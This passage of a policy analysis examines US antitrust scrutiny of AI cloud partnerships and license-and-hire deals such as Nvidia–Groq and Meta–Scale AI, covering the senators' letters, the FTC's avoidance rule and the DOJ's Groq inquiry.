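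OpenAI's defense against Musk supports the senators' concern about sensitive information. Musk had accused OpenAI of telling investors not to fund its competitors. OpenAI replied that it only stopped sharing confidential information with investors who took active stakes in competitors, and argued that they could misuse it to harm competition. The same reasoning applies to an investor that builds competing models, as Microsoft does. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone.

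The argument about lock-in has weakened. Anthropic already had two cloud providers as investors when the FTC began its study. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone, but by January 2026 it had promised to spend $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to a letter Warren sent the company that month. Oracle was not one of the cloud providers in the study, so competitors can evidently win some of this business. But Microsoft still owned 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI is not free to leave while it owes Microsoft $250 billion in future spending. New developers can also raise money. Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $11 billion by early 2025, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

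If the developers could have raised the money elsewhere and rented servers from the cheapest supplier, the exclusivity and spending commitments mainly protected the cloud providers. But if nobody else would have financed them on that scale, there might have been fewer strong developers without the deals. FTC staff, who had read the contracts, wrote that it was unclear whether developers could get the money and computing power without accepting the deals' other terms.

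### What the agencies and Congress did next

Neither agency appears to have sued over any of the three partnerships. In January 2025, the FTC was also investigating Microsoft for broader anticompetitive conduct and OpenAI over consumer protection, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Gains Antitrust Watchdog Support in OpenAI Battle*. The Microsoft investigation gave the agency a way to pursue the company's ties with OpenAI without relying on the study.

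DOJ came closer to undoing a partnership in its internet search case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search. In November, DOJ asked him to make Google sell its stakes in competing AI companies, which would have included Anthropic. DOJ dropped the request in March 2025, a month before the senators' letters, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. It was concerned that a forced sale could have unintended consequences for the AI industry, a concern similar to one that defenders of the partnerships raise. Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling left the Anthropic stake in place.

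Senator Elizabeth Warren had also introduced a bill in December 2024, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, with Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. Her office said it would make the Defense Department prioritize competition and resilience when buying AI and cloud services. Unlike the letters, the bill had Republican support, but it dealt with government purchases and would not have undone any partnership. It lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

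Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centers with Nvidia's chips. The plan resembles a cloud commitment because much of the money could return to the investor as sales. No member of Congress appears to have written to the FTC or DOJ about it. Warren's January 2026 letter to OpenAI covered the plan, but her main concern was a possible bailout, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, but it had promised $550 billion to Microsoft and Oracle alone.

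## License-and-hire deals and the agencies' response, 2026

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview on January 16, 2026, that the agency was beginning to examine license-and-hire deals to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Commissioner Mark Meador raised the same suspicion in a speech the day before.

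WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) finds two concerns in the officials' remarks: that companies may use these deals to evade premerger notification, and that a dominant firm may use them to buy off a young competitor. These concerns need different evidence and lead to different remedies, but the senators' letters of 2026 often don't clearly distinguish them.

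### The letter of February 4

Less than three weeks after the interview, Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, wrote to Ferguson and to Gail Slater, who then ran DOJ's Antitrust Division. They asked both agencies to scrutinize these deals and "block or reverse" any that violated antitrust law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They described three deals made since their first letter in July 2024, and recalled Google's earlier deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI and the deals involving Inflection and Adept.

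| Deal | Date | Reported price | What the large firm got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | A license, the founders and 30 employees |
| Meta–Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | 49% of the company, its chief executive and some technical staff |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A non-exclusive license, two co-founders and research staff |
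| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion or $17 billion | A non-exclusive license, the founder, the president and other staff |

Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares and labels data for training AI models, fits the pattern least well. Meta bought stock and took no license, so an agency could challenge the purchase under section 7 of the Clayton Act without arguing about licenses or know-how. Fridman nonetheless counts it among the deals that escaped premerger review, which would be possible if Meta's shares are nonvoting.

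Within weeks Scale had laid off 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, cut ties, as did many others, because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. One investor called the company a "gutted fish". These events mostly show harm to Scale, though the senators presented them as a warning. The departing customers presumably took their work to Scale's competitors, which may have gained from the deal. But the customers' departure suggests they feared that Meta could learn about their plans through a shared supplier.

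After OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding assistant, at a $3 billion valuation failed, Google hired the company's leaders and licensed its technology. Another start-up, Cognition AI, bought the rest of Windsurf the same month. What remained evidently had some value, though the senators could reply that Google had already taken the people most able to compete with it.

Google paid Character.AI more than twice the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company. According to the senators, DOJ was examining whether Google had broken antitrust law and whether it had structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. The press had reported the inquiry in May 2025, and DOJ does not appear to have announced a result.

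The senators also said that their 2024 letter had prompted the FTC's questions about Adept, though only the timing supports this. They again attributed to the FTC words about "locking in" market dominance that Lina Khan had written in a newspaper. They left out at least one similar deal, in which Amazon hired the founders and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a robotics start-up, in August 2024 and paid the company $380 million.

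### The letter to Nvidia

On March 19, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about Groq. Groq designs chips for inference, the work of running a trained AI model. Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs can also run inference, but Groq's chips do little else and reportedly use much less energy.

The letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) contains more evidence about markets than the senators' earlier letters. The senators put Nvidia's share at roughly 90% for high-end data center GPUs and 92% for personal computer GPUs. They wrote that AMD's share of the personal computer market had slipped from 12% in early 2024 to 8% a year later and 7% most recently. The trend is less steady than they made it look. An article in their footnotes put AMD at 6% in September 2025, and the headline of the article they cited for the 7% figure said Nvidia was losing ground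 to AMD.

Groq has little to do with personal computers. The senators gave no market shares for inference chips, and described that market as "more competitive" than the one for training. Their case could still succeed, because a dominant firm can harm competition by absorbing a small rival before it grows. But an agency would have to show that Groq was likely to become a serious competitor. The senators' evidence for this came mainly from one of Groq's investors, who said customers found its chips "meaningfully faster and cheaper" than Nvidia's, and from Groq's website, which advertised up to ten times the energy efficiency.

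The senators' best evidence concerns OpenAI, which had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference work. The talks ended after Nvidia's deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. In the letter, the senators wrote only that the purchase came "subsequently". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), the press release on the letter, states that OpenAI made the purchase "as a result". That is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because OpenAI was already a major Nvidia customer and might have made the purchase anyway.

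The senators also responded to the point that Groq can still license its technology to others. They argued that a chip design loses value as newer ones overtake it, and that Groq will struggle to improve its designs without the engineers who made them. Other companies would therefore be licensing technology that is falling behind, while Nvidia gets the improvements. The argument is plausible for chips, where each generation quickly replaces the last, but its strength depends on how many engineers left, which the senators did not know.

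They asked Huang what percentage of Groq's workforce Nvidia had hired or would hire, and what jobs those people would do. They requested a list of the assets involved and the terms of payment, and asked who would own Groq's chip designs and whether other companies could still license them. They also asked why Nvidia had not bought Groq outright, and whether it had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The deadline was April 3. It is unclear whether Nvidia answered.

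The price of Nvidia's deal with Groq remains uncertain. The senators took their figure of $20 billion from CNBC, which reported "about $20 billion" on the day the deal was announced. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, The Next Web suggests that one figure may cover only the license and the other may include the cost of hiring the staff, but it could not confirm this. Both sums are more than a hundred times the reporting threshold, so whether Nvidia had to file depends on what it acquired, not on which figure is correct.

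### What the avoidance rule covers

In both letters the senators quoted Rule 801.90, the FTC's rule against structuring deals to avoid notification, but changed its wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) covers devices for avoiding "the obligation to comply with the requirements of the act", and the senators replaced "the requirements of the act" with "[antitrust law]". They made the same substitution where the rule requires the agencies to apply "the act and these rules" to the substance of a deal.

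The rule refers to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, so it determines only whether a company had to file. The senators' bracketed wording makes it look like a general ban on designing deals to escape antitrust law. In the March letter, the senators cited the rule to support their statement that the agencies can still review license-and-hire deals for antitrust violations. The agencies do have that power, but it comes from laws such as section 7, which neither letter cites.

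Even read narrowly, the rule could cause trouble for Nvidia. FTC staff do not accept a legitimate business purpose as a defense if the benefit comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. When Toshiba sold its medical business to Canon in 2016, it wanted the money quickly to avoid bankruptcy. The staff thought this aim might be legitimate, but Toshiba could achieve it only by delaying the filing. The staff would have treated a tax advantage differently if it was unrelated to the filing.

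By that test, Nvidia would be in difficulty if it took a license to avoid the months of review that buying Groq would have meant. It would be safer if it wanted the chip designs and engineers but had no use for Groq's cloud business. So although the senators misquoted the rule, they asked a good question when they asked why Nvidia had not bought the company. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's top antitrust official said on March 26 that these deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting.

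The FTC had recently shown it was willing to invoke the principle. In November 2025 it warned the drugmaker Novo Nordisk about its plan to pay $6 billion for convertible stock in a smaller company, Metsera, before filing. The agency objected to companies splitting an acquisition into steps and filing only at the end. Unlike Novo Nordisk, which expected to end up owning Metsera, Nvidia has announced no plan to own Groq.

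As with Inflection, the agencies would still need to identify a reportable acquisition within the license and job offers. Fridman proposes that the acquired asset is the start-up's know-how. A 2019 order in a food distribution case gives this some support, because it defined the "business information" for sale to include employees' unwritten knowledge. Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge under an order, another can acquire it without one. She concedes that no such order has defined the employees themselves as assets.

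The FTC could also write a new rule. In 2013 it extended the filing requirement to more transfers of drug patent rights, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2015. The court accepted that the agency could write a rule for a single industry when deals in that industry had changed. Unlike a surprise prosecution, a similar rule for AI would give companies fair warning. But it would be harder to defend today, because the 2015 court deferred to the agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Fridman also warns against a rule aimed only at licenses, since the buyer could relabel the payment. Microsoft, for instance, could have paid Inflection more for the promise not to sue and less for the license.

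### Penalties and proof of harm

The government can win the daily penalty for failing to file without showing that a deal harmed anyone. FTC staff have written that the avoidance rule is not "even focused on the competitive effects of transactions". Past penalties have been small compared with the deals in the senators' letters. In 1992, the British construction company Beazer agreed to pay $760,000 after it used a partnership to buy shares in a takeover target without filing.

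To undo the Groq deal, DOJ or the FTC would ordinarily have to prove a section 7 violation, including probable harm to competition in a market such as inference chips. Evidence that Nvidia wanted to avoid a filing would not prove a violation, though internal documents that describe Groq as a threat might help.

Fridman wants the agencies to require filings so that they can review such deals before they close. After that, she argues, a court could perhaps cancel Nvidia's license, but it could not order engineers to return to Groq. She does not try to show that the deals are anticompetitive, and she acknowledges that the agencies might have approved them after a review.

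### Are the deals harmful?

Nvidia has publicly defended the deal by calling Groq "a prime example of the American system working as designed" to reward entrepreneurs and benefit consumers. Nvidia's customers may well have benefited. On March 16, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor that uses Groq's technology and, according to Warren's office, can speed up AI processing by up to 35 times. The senators treated the processor as evidence that Nvidia had absorbed a competitor, but it could also show that Nvidia brought a good design to many more buyers than Groq could have reached. The Next Web points out that Nvidia did not explain in its statement why it chose a license.

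One innocent explanation for these deals is that few people can do the work. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) describes license-and-hire deals as an increasingly common way for large technology firms to secure scarce AI talent. Workers are free to leave their jobs, and antitrust enforcers usually welcome employers competing for them with higher pay. A rule that treated hiring as an acquisition could make it harder for engineers to change jobs.

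Fridman replies that companies recruiting staff do not normally pay the old employer hundreds of millions of dollars. She compares the license fees with those in AI licensing deals since 2020, which ranged from $500,000 to $50 million a year. The comparison is rough, because those deals were for data rather than software, but the gap is so large that the license alone probably does not explain the payments. This makes it more likely that the large firms were buying something close to a business, but it does not show that they harmed competition.

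The effect on workers may also change over time. An engineer who gets an offer from Nvidia gains at once, but economic research by Heski Bar-Isaac, Justin Johnson and Volker Nocke, which Fridman cites, finds that buying companies for their staff can leave fewer independent employers competing for specialists and give those that remain more power over pay. That is a reason to examine how many employers are left, but neither letter contains evidence on this.

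In its reply to the senators, HSF Kramer stresses that Groq survived. Groq still runs a cloud service for AI inference and can license its designs to anyone. The European Commission applied a more demanding test to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which it classed as a merger. It asked whether everything needed for the start-up's market position had moved to the buyer, and whether the start-up had then changed its business. Groq would be a closer case because it kept its cloud service. The Next Web reports that Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild. Investors would be unlikely to consider that for a company with no real business, but a company that needs to rebuild is a weaker competitor than it was.

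Founders and investors often do well from these deals, and the prospect of a large payout encourages people to start and fund companies. If the agencies blocked both purchases and license-and-hire deals, some start-ups might never find backers. But the gains are uneven. Fridman reports that Accel, an early investor in Scale, expected to receive $2.5 billion, while Adept's backers only recovered their money. Employees the buyer does not hire often lose the value of their shares. Fridman fears this will make it harder for start-ups to recruit, because new employees cannot know whether the founders will leave without them. If she is right, the harm to competition would come slowly, from companies that never form, and would be very hard for an agency to prove in a case about a single deal.

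### The Justice Department's Groq inquiry

Omeed Assefi, by then the acting head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, told Reuters in March that conduct that appears aimed at avoiding merger review is "more of a red flag" to him than a deal that goes through the process. He did not mention that his division was already looking into Groq. The *New York Times* first reported the inquiry on September 9, citing two people familiar with the matter.

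According to Reuters' summary of the *Times* report, DOJ opened the inquiry shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025. It has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, a question the senators also put to Huang. DOJ could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. If the reported dates are right, the inquiry probably began before the senators' February letter.

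The expected remedy suggests that DOJ is mainly interested in whether Nvidia should have filed for merger review. DOJ would then not have to prove harm to competition, but Nvidia could say it relied on the FTC's long-standing treatment of non-exclusive licenses. The government's case would be stronger if Nvidia's documents showed that its executives wanted the whole company and chose a license to avoid the review.

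Nvidia has continued to make such deals, paying $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI start-up, and hiring 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web. This pattern may make it easier to argue that the structure is a deliberate device, though it could equally show that Nvidia believes the structure is lawful. Neither DOJ nor Nvidia appears to have announced an outcome of the Groq inquiry by early December 2026, and Ferguson's FTC review does not appear to have produced a case or new guidance.

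### The dispute over antitrust relief

In autumn 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request concerned agreements among competitors rather than deals between a large firm and a start-up. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop risk violating the Sherman Act, even if their purpose is safety. In April, Assefi had said he wanted the United States to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the law through "information-sharing and collaboration", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. It is unclear how Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal answered the companies' request. On September 15, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask Washington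 for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
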